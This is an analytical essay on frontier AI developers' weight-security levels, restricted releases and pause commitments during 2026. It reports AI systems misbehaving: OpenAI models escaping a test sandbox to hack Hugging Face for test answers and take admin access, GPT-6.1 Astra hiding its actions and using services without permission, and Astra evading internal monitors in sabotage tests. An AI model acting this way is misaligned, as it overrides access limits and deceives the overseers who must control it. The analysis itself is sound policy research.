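| SL4 | The most capable states, in their ordinary operations |
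| SL5 | The same states, when the theft is a top priority |

The last two levels involve the same attackers but differ in how much effort they make. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of detailed requirements for the top level, describes attackers with "expertise years ahead of the public state of the art". The scale also covers theft without hacking, such as bribing an employee or walking out with a hard drive. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, counts 38 distinct ways to reach the weights.

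RAND thought SL5 was not yet possible and wrote, in a sentence Anthropic quotes, that it "will likely require assistance from the national security community." A company can encrypt its files and hire guards, but only an intelligence agency is likely to know which of the company's suppliers or employees a foreign service has recruited. It would therefore be unfair to fault developers for not having reached SL5, but RAND did not say that SL4 was not yet possible or would likely require such help.

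### What the developers promise

The companies' promises are hard to compare because some name the attackers they expect to stop and others list the controls they use. OpenAI mostly lists controls. In May 2026, it published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code (OpenAI, 2026). Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* lists encrypted weights, approval by more than one person and compliance with general standards such as ISO 27001. Outsiders can check whether a company is certified to such a standard, but businesses in many industries hold the same certificates, so holding one doesn't show that a developer could keep out a foreign government.

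Google DeepMind used RAND's scale in its 2025 framework, recommending roughly SL2 for most of the dangerous abilities and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. In its August 2025 framework, xAI promised security that could stop a determined thief without state backing. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable, which leaves it considerable discretion.

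Anthropic's promises are the easiest to track, because its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a log of every change since 2023. The safeguards Anthropic activated in May 2025, which it calls ASL-3, include a security standard as well as filters. At first the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly skilled employees whom a foreign state has recruited or coerced. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

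Anthropic justified this by pointing to the harm ASL-3 is meant to prevent. A biological attack becomes more likely when large numbers of people can use an unguarded model, and Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to give them that access. It added that few employees would be able to steal the weights.

The argument is reasonable for an insider who sells the weights to one government. It is weaker for one who posts them online, since that would give everyone an unguarded model, and Anthropic can't undo a leak the way it can patch a jailbreak. The exclusion also makes ASL-3 weaker than RAND's SL3, which covers insiders. Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month it had to start meeting it, so it may have done so to make the standard easier to meet. But it announced the change publicly, and it may still have defenses against the attackers the standard leaves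 out.

### SL4 for the industry, but not for one company

Anthropic's current policy, dated July 2026, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For the industry, it recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate the work of top research teams. For itself, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and "moonshot" research into stopping the best-resourced attackers. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own.

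Its reason is that if only careful companies accept the burden, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace of development. For security, the strength of this reason depends on what thieves could steal from rivals. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and each has an independent 10% chance of losing its weights in a given year. The chance that thieves get at least one model is 41%. If one developer makes theft impossible, that chance falls only to 34%. If the other four have already done so, the fifth can cut the chance from 10% to zero by doing the same.

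The argument fails when one developer is well ahead. Thieves could then get the most dangerous model only from that developer, so its security would matter whatever its rivals did. Anthropic partly allows for this in its policy, where it commits to doing more if it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research.

In the policy, Anthropic also promises to make "a significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and could match it at similar or lower cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. This promise may rarely apply to security, because strong evidence about a competitor's defenses is hard to get.

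### What is known of the practice

The Financial Times reported on December 4, 2026, that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to a summary by Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Companies at that level should be able to keep out most criminals but not skilled state hackers. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

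Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair, and it shows how little even specialists can see from outside. But Anthropic had already conceded much of RAND's point in an August 2026 risk report, where it said its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. Its security targets still excluded sophisticated insiders and states using chains of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer met the standard such models required.

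Smaller breaches fit this picture, though they don't show that anyone has stolen weights. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors used Anthropic's models without authorization, including Mythos, which was exposed for about two weeks without its biological filters. An outside tip alerted Anthropic to the gap, which it closed the same day.

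Anthropic's internal monitoring also did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report. Much less is public about Google, Meta and xAI, which the Financial Times report did not rate. The White House study's low scores for weight security measured only what companies disclosed.

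### Why security lags

Strict security has all the disadvantages that the adoption rule would predict, plus one that the rule leaves out, the need for secrecy. A company can publish its safety framework without weakening it, but a detailed description of its defenses would help a thief plan an attack. A developer that reached SL4 would therefore have trouble proving it. Its rivals would feel little pressure to catch up, and those that wanted to copy its methods would have no public design to work from, unlike with Anthropic's misuse classifiers.

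Isolation also hinders researchers, who want to run, alter and retrain a model from many machines without asking permission each time. *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights published by the research group FAR.AI, mentions that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. When OpenAI tightened its controls in July 2026, it said this came "at the cost of research velocity" (OpenAI, 2026). A company at SL4 would have to accept a similar slowdown permanently, while its rivals kept working at full speed.

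Customers have little reason to pay for securing model weights, because their own service continues as before if a foreign state steals the model. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that AI developers' spending on security didn't match what they say about the risks. She thought they could do much more and that governments should require it.

### Why trade secrets don't close the gap

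The companies have a strong interest of their own in stopping theft, since a model can cost billions of dollars to develop and a thief could undercut its maker. They act on that interest. OpenAI, for example, has hired from the CIA, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Security is therefore a harder case for the adoption rule than it first appears, since h, the harm to the developer itself, is clearly well above zero.

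But h may be large enough to justify SL3 without justifying SL4. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $5 billion in lost business and cost everyone else $100 billion. The table uses invented figures for the yearly chance of theft and the yearly cost of security, which includes the cost of slower research.

| Step | Yearly chance of theft | Worth to the developer | Worth to everyone | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
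| Basic security to SL3 | 50% to 10% | $2 billion | $42 billion | $0.5 billion |
| SL3 to SL4 | 10% to 2% | $0.4 billion | $8.4 billion | $2 billion |

The developer would pay for the first step but not the second, even though the second step's benefit to society is more than four times its cost. SL3 already stops most thieves who want money, so the second step costs the company more and adds less protection.

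The commercial loss from theft may also be limited. A stolen model loses much of its market value when the next generation comes out, perhaps within a year, but it remains just as useful for designing a weapon. Rivals can also obtain some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI describe Chinese firms sending millions of requests to American models and training their own on the answers, which the agencies say saved the firms considerable time and money. If competitors are already learning from a model this way, securing its weights protects less of the developer's business.

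Many of the most valuable secrets are training methods and design know-how, which are spread across code, documents and people's heads rather than stored in the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal them and notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen may be enough. A company worried about its competitive position might sensibly put additional security spending into protecting this knowledge instead of the weights. Some of that spending, such as on staff checks, would also protect the weights, but a specially isolated data center for the weights would do much less to protect the know-how.

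### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped a test environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in search of answers to the test. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack and had reduced their safeguards to see the full extent of their abilities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the models' activity in the incident to a research model that the company never meant to release.

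The models obtained a limited amount of Hugging Face's private data, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no evidence of tampering with its public models. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. They were looking for test answers, not weights, but a model with that much control over a laboratory's computers is a kind of insider. Anthropic's policy now includes AI systems among the insiders it plans to monitor.

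OpenAI missed several chances to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams noticed some agents reaching the internet without permission. On July 5 the company opened a security incident, fixed the faults it knew about and then resumed testing, but the leaders of that response had not understood the importance of what the team saw. The break-in began within a week. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, three days before OpenAI's own alarms led to an investigation, and OpenAI publicly took responsibility on July 21.

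Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the independent research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, but that OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. The public therefore depends on OpenAI's account of the warnings in May.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. OpenAI had not applied those safeguards to the models in these tests, and it wasn't running its monitors there either. It later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, although it had improved that system using what it learned from the incident.

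So OpenAI protected the models its customers used better than the ones in its own laboratory. This fits the claim that visible practices do better than hidden ones, and here the comparison is within one company that had already built the tools. The computing power needed to monitor every test probably played some part too. OpenAI had a good reason to switch off refusals in a test of hacking ability, but that reason did not apply to monitoring.

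### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI tightened access to model weights, isolated risky work and monitored more of it. It also paused some training and wrote clearer rules on who can stop a training run and who can approve restarting it.

These measures were not enough at first. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports another escape from a training environment in September. In October OpenAI announced that it would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training, according to Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that by November a central system could halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That figure excludes the time needed to notice the problem and give the order, so it is not directly comparable with the two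 and a half hours in September.

### Copying, shock or fear of regulation

Copying explains little of what happened at OpenAI. The company began tightening its controls as part of its own investigation and did not cite a rival's example. Its explanations weren't entirely consistent, however. In August it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). It also cited the hacking ability of its unreleased Astra model, which triggered requirements in its safety framework. But OpenAI identified that danger on August 7, more than two weeks after announcing the first controls, so the Hugging Face accident must explain those. Both causes probably contributed to the later controls.

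Anthropic and Meta then disclosed incidents of their own. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* says OpenAI's case prompted these disclosures. The two companies may partly have been copying OpenAI, because once one company has admitted to such an incident, a rival that stays silent about its own takes a bigger risk if the story comes out. But disclosing an incident takes far less work than rebuilding a research environment, and the disclosures don't show that either company rebuilt one. If both did, their own accidents would be enough to explain it. Meta's incident had a different immediate cause, a mistake by an outside testing company, so the fix for OpenAI's laboratory would not necessarily have helped.

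Fear of regulation came after OpenAI's first controls were in place. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report republished by the office of Representative Ted Lieu, describes lawmakers stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August. The prospect of such a law is a more plausible influence on the rapid shutdown system that OpenAI described in November than on those controls, since the bill's name suggests lawmakers wanted a system of that kind. By then, the White House Accord had also committed the company to internal controls. OpenAI had a practical reason to build the system anyway, because it had just taken two and a half hours to stop an agent.

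The hardening did less to protect against thieves. Stricter isolation and tighter access to weights should help against both a runaway model and a spy, but in December the reviews still put OpenAI at or just below SL3. The accident had shown everyone, including customers and lawmakers, what could happen when a model escapes. No known theft of a frontier model's weights has yet put the same pressure on companies to prevent theft.

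## Withholding or restricting capable models

A developer may decide that a model is too dangerous to release to some or all of the public, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did in 2026. Competitors will probably be slow to copy this, because a company earns nothing from customers it turns away, though some restrictions turn away far more customers than others.

| What the developer does | What the public can use | What the developer gives up | Example |
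|---|---|---|---|
| Never releases the model | Nothing | All sales of the model | GPT-6.1 Astra (so far) |
| Delays the release | The model, but later | Extra sales during the delay | GPT-6 Astra |
| Releases it to selected users | Nothing | Sales to everyone else | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Releases it with some abilities blocked | Everything except those abilities | Sales that depend on those abilities | Claude Fable 5 |

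A developer can restrict one version of a model and release another to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2, for vetted organizations, and Fable 5.2, for everyone else, are the same underlying model. Open-weight developers can delay or withhold a model, but they can't choose who uses it once they publish its weights.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

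By then, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, had published their own equivalent of the full model, using about $50,000 worth of computing. They released it in August, six months into the nine months that OpenAI held its model back.

### The releases of 2026

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. The program was meant to make OpenAI's models more useful to people who defend computer systems, while still forbidding data theft and malware writing. OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits to teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

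Anthropic's restriction was much stricter. On April 7 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model, and said it didn't plan a general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access through a program called Project Glasswing. The vendor blog WaveSpeed lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase among the launch partners, and counts more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Amazon also offered the model to approved customers of its cloud service. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) says access went first to companies critical to the internet and maintainers of open-source software, so they could strengthen their code and share what they learned.

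Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Willison that it planned to release such models to the public once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous answers, which it would refine on a less risky model. Willison considered the extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off". In June, about two months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with those abilities blocked.

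About a week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI expanded its own program by giving vetted defenders GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security requests. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports that OpenAI demonstrated it to about 50 federal cyber defenders in Washington, and that government applicants went through the same vetting as businesses. In late April OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which it called its smartest model yet. It restricted only a specialized version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to a limited preview in May, as OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes.

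OpenAI was more worried about its next model, Astra. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its safety framework. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and delayed the release. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

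Further tests confirmed the concern. OpenAI reported on September 1 that Astra had broken out of a hardened web browser and run commands on the underlying computer. The company still judged its safeguards good enough for release. On September 3, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced hacking abilities, but OpenAI planned to give more defenders access later.

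OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the first public warning, but it had not announced a launch date, so the delay may have been less than a month. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* had asked whether the company's caution would survive commercial pressure. The short delay doesn't settle that question, because OpenAI added safeguards in the meantime. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the rules on hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

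OpenAI imposed its next restriction for a different reason, the model's own conduct. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that the model tried to hide what it had or hadn't done and used outside services without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up too easily on difficult tasks.

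OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 50 days after the cancellation. Paying ChatGPT users and developers using OpenAI's API got access the same day (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). The model came with stricter cyber safeguards, which OpenAI warned might interfere with some legitimate security work (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates*).

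### Which restrictions spread

The dates partly support the idea that restricted release spread from Anthropic to OpenAI. OpenAI gave vetted defenders a specialized model about a week after Anthropic did, and by September it was limiting the hacking abilities of its best model. But OpenAI's access program was two months older than Mythos Preview, so Anthropic's example could at most have made OpenAI expand the program sooner. OpenAI may also have influenced Anthropic, which now has a Cyber Verification Program that serves much the same purpose as OpenAI's.

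OpenAI did not copy the most expensive part of Anthropic's approach, keeping its best model from the public. It released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. But OpenAI rated all its models before Astra below the Critical level, so it may have had nothing as dangerous to withhold. Astra was a better test of whether OpenAI would withhold a model, and OpenAI released it broadly within a month of its first warning.

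By early September the two companies had arrived at nearly the same arrangement, in which each sold its best model to the public with dangerous abilities blocked and gave vetted users fuller access. Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available on September 1, according to *How to Use Claude Mythos* from the unofficial guide mythos.one, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. This arrangement is the least expensive restriction in the table above, because most customers never ask for the blocked abilities.

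Even this similarity could have arisen without copying. Both companies had models that could find and exploit unknown flaws, and both wanted to sell those models to defenders without arming criminals. Both also had to go through a voluntary federal review process, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

In the same August article, Axios described Anthropic and OpenAI as diverging. Anthropic argued in a 186-page report that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, days before OpenAI announced one. Anthropic's defense of its existing approach suggests that competition was not pushing both companies toward ever greater caution.

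OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can take an expensive step without a rival taking it first, but it is weaker evidence that such steps spread. Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions also represent only a small part of the industry. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, for instance, had rejected the need for a coordinated slowdown (Sunil, 2026, *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns*).

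### How much the restrictions cost

Developers can sell limited access to a model. *Claude Mythos Preview*, on the unofficial site Claude Fast, lists a price for Glasswing partners of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic also offered $100 million in usage credits, so the early partners didn't pay full price for everything. But the credits cost Anthropic only the computing they use, and through them about 50 important organizations got to know its best model.

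Restriction also attracts attention. Anthropic published a 244-page report on Mythos Preview, its first for a model it wasn't offering for general sale, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The report let outsiders examine Anthropic's reasons, but it was also excellent advertising. Two weeks after the announcement, Axios described companies and government agencies as "clamoring" for the latest tools of this kind. In the adoption rule, a well-publicized restriction has a high v and a high R, and the selected users reduce c by paying.

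A shortage of computing power could further reduce the cost of restricting a model. Suppose a developer's chips are all busy running an older model that earns $1 million an hour. A new model needs five times as much computing for each answer and sells for five times the price. Switching every chip to the new model would still earn $1 million an hour, so the developer would lose no immediate income by restricting it. Mythos Preview's high price suggests it was expensive to run, but that is not evidence that Anthropic restricted it to save chips.

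Later prices suggest that scarcity was not the main reason Anthropic restricted Mythos. Anthropic now charges $8 and $40 for Mythos 5.2, about a third of the preview's price and the same as OpenAI charges for GPT-6.2 Astra, which doesn't require vetting. If Anthropic had restricted Mythos mainly because it was expensive to run or because exclusivity raised its price, it would probably have dropped the vetting by now. However, Anthropic also loses much less business by vetting than it did in April, since the public can buy the same model under the name Fable.

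The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to dismiss as good business. No selected customers paid for the model, and OpenAI had to admit just before its annual developer conference that the model was deceptive. But GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and still on sale, so customers still had a good model. Buyers would also dislike the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, so the harm to OpenAI itself, h, was larger than it would be for a model that mainly endangered strangers.

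The risk of losing employees may also have influenced OpenAI. Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios in August that even more of the company's researchers would have left if it hadn't slowed down. OpenAI made the decision alone. Kate Devlin, who studies AI and society at King's College London, said the cancellation was a reminder that companies "rather than regulatory bodies" decide what is safe.

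### How long a restriction can help

A restriction on a closed model works only until someone else offers the same abilities without it. Late-2026 estimates of how long that takes vary by ability. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on general benchmarks, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. For cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

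If a gap of six to seven months also applied to Mythos Preview, criminals could have downloaded a model with similar hacking ability between early October and early November 2026. Defenders with access since April would have had half a year to prepare. In general, if the developer restricts a model for r months and an open-weight equivalent appears after L months, then

head start = the smaller of r and L

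With L at 6.5 months, a three-month restriction gives defenders the full three months, but a year-long restriction gives them only 6.5 months. This assumes that nobody steals the model and that no closed rival releases an equivalent without similar limits.

To illustrate how much those months matter, suppose that the new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software and that defenders with access fix 20% of the remaining flaws each month.

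| Head start | Flaws still open when attackers get a similar model |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| 1 month | 800 |
| 3 months | 512 |
| 6.5 months | 234 |

Real defenders would probably make less progress, because a fix helps only after people install it, and an attacker can study a published fix to learn how to attack anyone who hasn't. Hospitals and small businesses outside the access program depend on their suppliers to find flaws. But even if progress is slower, a few months can make a large difference. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls this period a "defender's window" and recommends that governments use it to modernize their defenses. In biology, the same head start would help much less if, as Amodei argues, a defense against a new virus would take years.

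A delay gives defenders a head start only if they can use the model in the meantime. OpenAI's August delay gave its engineers time to build safeguards, and the company planned tests with government agencies and safety groups. But most defenders had to wait for the release. Mythos Preview helped defenders more because its partners could start fixing their software at once.

Restriction may also make L longer. Some open-weight developers train their models on answers from American models, which they can't do without access to them. Their models can still learn general skills from Fable's answers, but not the hacking techniques Fable refuses to demonstrate. This may be one reason open-weight models trail further in cybersecurity than overall, but the two estimates of how far they trail used different methods, so comparing them can't show this.

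### Models that only employees use

Keeping a model from the public stops criminals from paying for access to it, but the model can still cause harm when the company uses it internally. The research model responsible for most of the activity in the Hugging Face break-in had never been on sale. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has since deactivated it.

OpenAI had a similar problem with another unreleased model, which it had trained to work on difficult tasks for long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a limited trial among employees revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build better tests and then restored limited use. OpenAI credited the model with disproving a well-known conjecture in geometry, but Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access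 after safety failures*, explains that the persistence that made the model useful also gave it more chances to do things users hadn't wanted.

Letting employees use a model before customers do can serve as a test, and a company can watch a few hundred employees more closely than millions of customers. But a model that is too dangerous to sell may be even more dangerous inside the company, where it may be able to reach confidential code, research computers and the weights of other models. For this reason, OpenAI considers running coding agents internally and training new models among its riskiest activities.

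OpenAI now requires a model to pass an alignment test, which checks whether it behaves as intended, before employees can use it. Jain said the company wants its models to be safe both internally and after release, but has "an extremely high bar" for those it ships to users. A model could presumably fail that bar and still be allowed inside the company, so employees may keep using a model after its release is canceled.

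Monitoring is a second safeguard, but it may become less reliable as models gain control over their written reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when researchers asked it to attempt sabotage. Astra behaved better without such instructions. In a test modeled on the Hugging Face incident, it never tried to break into surrounding systems, while Sol tried in 56% of runs. The immediate danger may therefore have fallen, but OpenAI is less likely to notice if a future model behaves worse.

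Competition gives companies less reason to restrict internal use than public release. Anyone can see that Anthropic doesn't sell Mythos to the public, but outsiders can't easily see what Anthropic's or OpenAI's employees do with unreleased models. A developer can also use a withheld model to help build the next one, so it may extend its lead over rivals despite losing some sales, while the public credits it with restraint.

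## Pausing development: what companies promised and what they did

Pausing training is a stronger precaution than only withholding a model, and usually a more expensive one, because it also stops the developer from using the withheld model to build the next one. By the end of 2025, eight of the twelve companies with safety frameworks had written down conditions for halting development. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to halt development, but within months both Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped some of their training.

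### How a conditional pause works

A conditional pause commitment adds a promise to pause to the if-then commitments in a safety framework. If a model reaches a capability threshold before the required safeguard is ready, the company will stop training or delay the release until the safeguard is in place.

The length of the pause therefore depends on how late the safeguard is. Suppose a company expects to reach a threshold in 12 months and needs 10 months to build the safeguard. It can then keep its promise without pausing. If faster progress brings the threshold forward to 7 months, the same promise requires a 3-month pause, and if the company can't build the safeguard at all, the pause never ends.

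Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, contained the best-known promise to pause. In the key passage, which Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) reproduces in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company said it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. Under OpenAI's December 2023 framework, the company rated each model's risks from low to critical and could develop a model further only if the risk remaining after safeguards was high or lower. Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework was looser. If a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would either put development or release on hold or take other measures, such as more precise tests.

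As written, OpenAI's rule was the strictest about training. The "and/or" in Anthropic's rule allowed it to keep training a model and delay only the release, and Google DeepMind could respond with more tests. All three companies judged for themselves whether a model had crossed the threshold, and they could rewrite their rules.

Anthropic's promise also had an exception. According to GovAI, the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing recklessly toward catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other frontier developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

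### Anthropic's three reasons for withdrawing

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic published a third version of the policy that left out the promise. It gave three reasons: the thresholds were ambiguous in practice, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might not be able to build the safeguards that the higher thresholds required.

The ambiguity weakened Anthropic's case to other companies but did little harm to its own precautions, because the company switched on the safeguards when it was unsure. Ambiguity alone is a reason to write better thresholds rather than to give up pausing.

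The second reason Anthropic gave was that it had hoped governments would be ready to coordinate by the time its models reached the higher thresholds, but policy had instead shifted toward competitiveness and growth. The accidents of the following summer did little to change this. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes President Trump saying in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes". The voluntary White House Accord followed a few days later.

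The third reason is the strongest, because a temporary pause becomes endless if it depends on a safeguard that no company can build alone. Anthropic's example of such a safeguard was SL5, but that example makes the old promise look harder to keep than it was. GovAI equates the next security standard in the old policy with the less demanding SL4. Anthropic could also have met its later standards by defining them loosely, but it said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

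Anthropic kept its existing filters and security but replaced its promise to pause with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding goals that it grades itself on. GovAI points out that Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards, which it could relax if rivals had none. It now starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them only if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

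### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Many critics objected less to the new policy than to what Anthropic's staff had said about the old one. Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". Some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect the company against state-backed hackers. When someone complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy.

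Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic benefited enormously from this impression. That is plausible, because recruits and critics give a company credit as soon as it makes a conditional promise to pause, but the company has to pause only if a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready. Anthropic withdrew its promise as that situation was getting closer, explaining that it wanted to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels".

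The charge has weaknesses. Habryka's account rests mostly on private conversations, and Hubinger maintains that he only said where the lines were and did not claim they would never move. The policy had always allowed revisions. But GovAI, which is more sympathetic to Anthropic, agrees that the company gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it.

GovAI defends the withdrawal by comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and later used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly and explain why, which GovAI considers the best option. Habryka also thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy, which he considers unworkable, but he wants the company held to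 account for having made the promise.

Anthropic had a fourth option, which was to promise a pause of limited length, for instance up to two months whenever a safeguard was late, followed by a public decision on whether to go on. This would have avoided an endless pause while keeping some of what GovAI thought Anthropic was giving up. A pause is a credible signal that a company takes a risk seriously, because the company gives something up by pausing. People won't react the same way to a report that the risk is unacceptable if the company carries on. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reports Chris Painter of METR's concern that a more flexible policy could have a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company rationalizes one small step after another.

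Few people expected the old promise to produce a pause. GovAI had already thought a pause unlikely, and a prediction market Habryka set up on the question stood at about 0%. Mowshowitz wrote in April that he would publicly admit he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and made an important sacrifice to do so.

### What each company stopped

The pauses of 2026 differed in size and cause.

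| Company and dates | What stopped | What continued | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July | Frontier models running code or using internet-connected tools in research clusters | Work that OpenAI cleared case by case | Hugging Face break-in |
| OpenAI, from August 7 | Work on Astra without stricter security | Work on Astra with it | Possible "Critical" hacking ability |
| OpenAI, two weeks, announced August 18 | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Other training, but not the largest planned run | Both of the above |
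| Anthropic, several weeks in summer | High-risk reinforcement learning and hacking tests on unreleased models | Other training | Its own incidents |
| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Work on less capable models | An agent reached the internet |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model | Work on existing models | None, according to Anthropic |

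Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. Pretraining comes earlier, when a model learns from enormous amounts of text.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's August 7 decision to halt some work on Astra is the clearest example so far of a conditional pause commitment taking effect. OpenAI acted without being certain that the model had reached the Critical threshold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) confirms that the company's framework required it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. But OpenAI seems to have kept only part of its promise. Fortune (2026) says the framework commits the company to pausing development of such a model, whereas OpenAI let some of Astra's training continue under the new security controls.

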